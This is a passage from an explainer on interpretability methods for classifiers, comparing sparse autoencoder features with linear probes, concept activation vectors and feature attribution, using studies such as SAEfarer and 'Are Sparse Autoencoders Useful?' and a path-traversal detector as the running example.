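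Kerrigan and colleagues tested SAEfarer with five PhD students who worked on interpretability. After some training, each student explored the news classifier for 30 minutes. They rated SAEfarer's usability 79 out of 100 on average, which counts as "good", and found the rankings helpful. They also wanted to see whole articles and groups of related features, and some doubted the quality of the autoencoder. When a user pasted in a short excerpt, a feature's activation could differ from the original because the surrounding text was missing.

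The evaluation shows that trained users can work with the tool, but it didn't measure whether their conclusions about the classifier were correct. Kerrigan and colleagues also point out that the rankings show only correlation. The natural next step would be to remove the highest-ranked features and check whether the classifier's output changes.

### Autoencoder features or linear probes?

If autoencoder features corresponded to concepts, a linear probe (a classifier like the one behind a CAV) should do well with only a few of them, especially when training data are scarce. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising happy tweets. Probes on autoencoder features beat the best ordinary method on only 2.2% of the tasks. They also had no overall advantage when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced or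 labels were wrong.

The main tests used only the last token of each text. When the autoencoder probes could use all tokens, they outperformed the ordinary probes 19.6% of the time on a set of 60 tasks, but this fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could use all tokens too. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that some studies favouring autoencoders used only last-token baselines, but caution that this may not explain all of the disagreement.

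A feature that seemed to represent "living room" detected the phrase almost perfectly in English (AUC 0.99) but much less well after translation into French (AUC 0.64), because it was not active on the French words. An HTTP feature named "path traversal" could similarly fail when the attack is spelled differently, for example with "%2e%2e/".

Later tests also favour simpler methods. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial activations with known features, linear probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, and the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026), selecting one existing coordinate per class detected labels better than selecting one autoencoder feature.

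Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend autoencoders in *Position*. They accept much of this evidence but argue that it concerns the wrong task. A probe needs labelled examples of a known concept, and it has an advantage on such concepts because an autoencoder's rebuilt activation contains less information than the original. An autoencoder can list concepts that nobody thought to label, and researchers have used such lists to find which topics predict clicks on headlines.

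Kantamneni and colleagues found a sparse autoencoder feature that separated human from AI-written text but was mainly active on punctuation. It exposed a shortcut in the dataset, where the AI texts ended with a full stop more often than the human ones. An ordinary probe revealed the same shortcut when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text and looked at where it scored highest. However, they concede that an autoencoder can separate several cues that a probe would combine into one direction.

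Peng and colleagues' argument seems right as a guide to choosing a method, and Lamsiyah and colleagues give similar advice. To test for path traversal, an analyst should start with a linear probe or a CAV. An autoencoder is more useful for finding unknown shortcuts, but attribution takes less work as a first attempt. Marmello's work found "filename" with LIME, an attribution method.

The analyst can also combine the methods by using an autoencoder feature's direction, d(i), in place of a CAV. Its dot product with the gradient of the Dir-Traversal logit gives a sensitivity without any concept examples, though the analyst still has to name the feature and check it on new spellings.

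| | Feature attribution | CAV | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | The classifier's outputs (SHAP, LIME) or its gradients | Activations, gradients, concept examples and counterexamples | Activations of many tokens or texts, training time and someone to name the features |
| What it answers | Which parts of this input moved the score? | Does a step towards this named concept raise the class's logit? | Which recurring patterns do the activations contain? |
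| Inputs of different lengths | Scores each text separately, but class averages are hard to interpret | Needs one vector per text or a way to combine token vectors | Processes one token at a time |
| How it fails | Splits credit among spellings and scores unnatural inputs | Finds a direction for something other than the named concept | Mixes meanings, misses concepts or finds features with little effect |
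| Useful check | Replace the highest-scoring parts and compare with random parts | Test new spellings, and compare with random CAVs | Test the name on near misses, then remove the feature inside the network |
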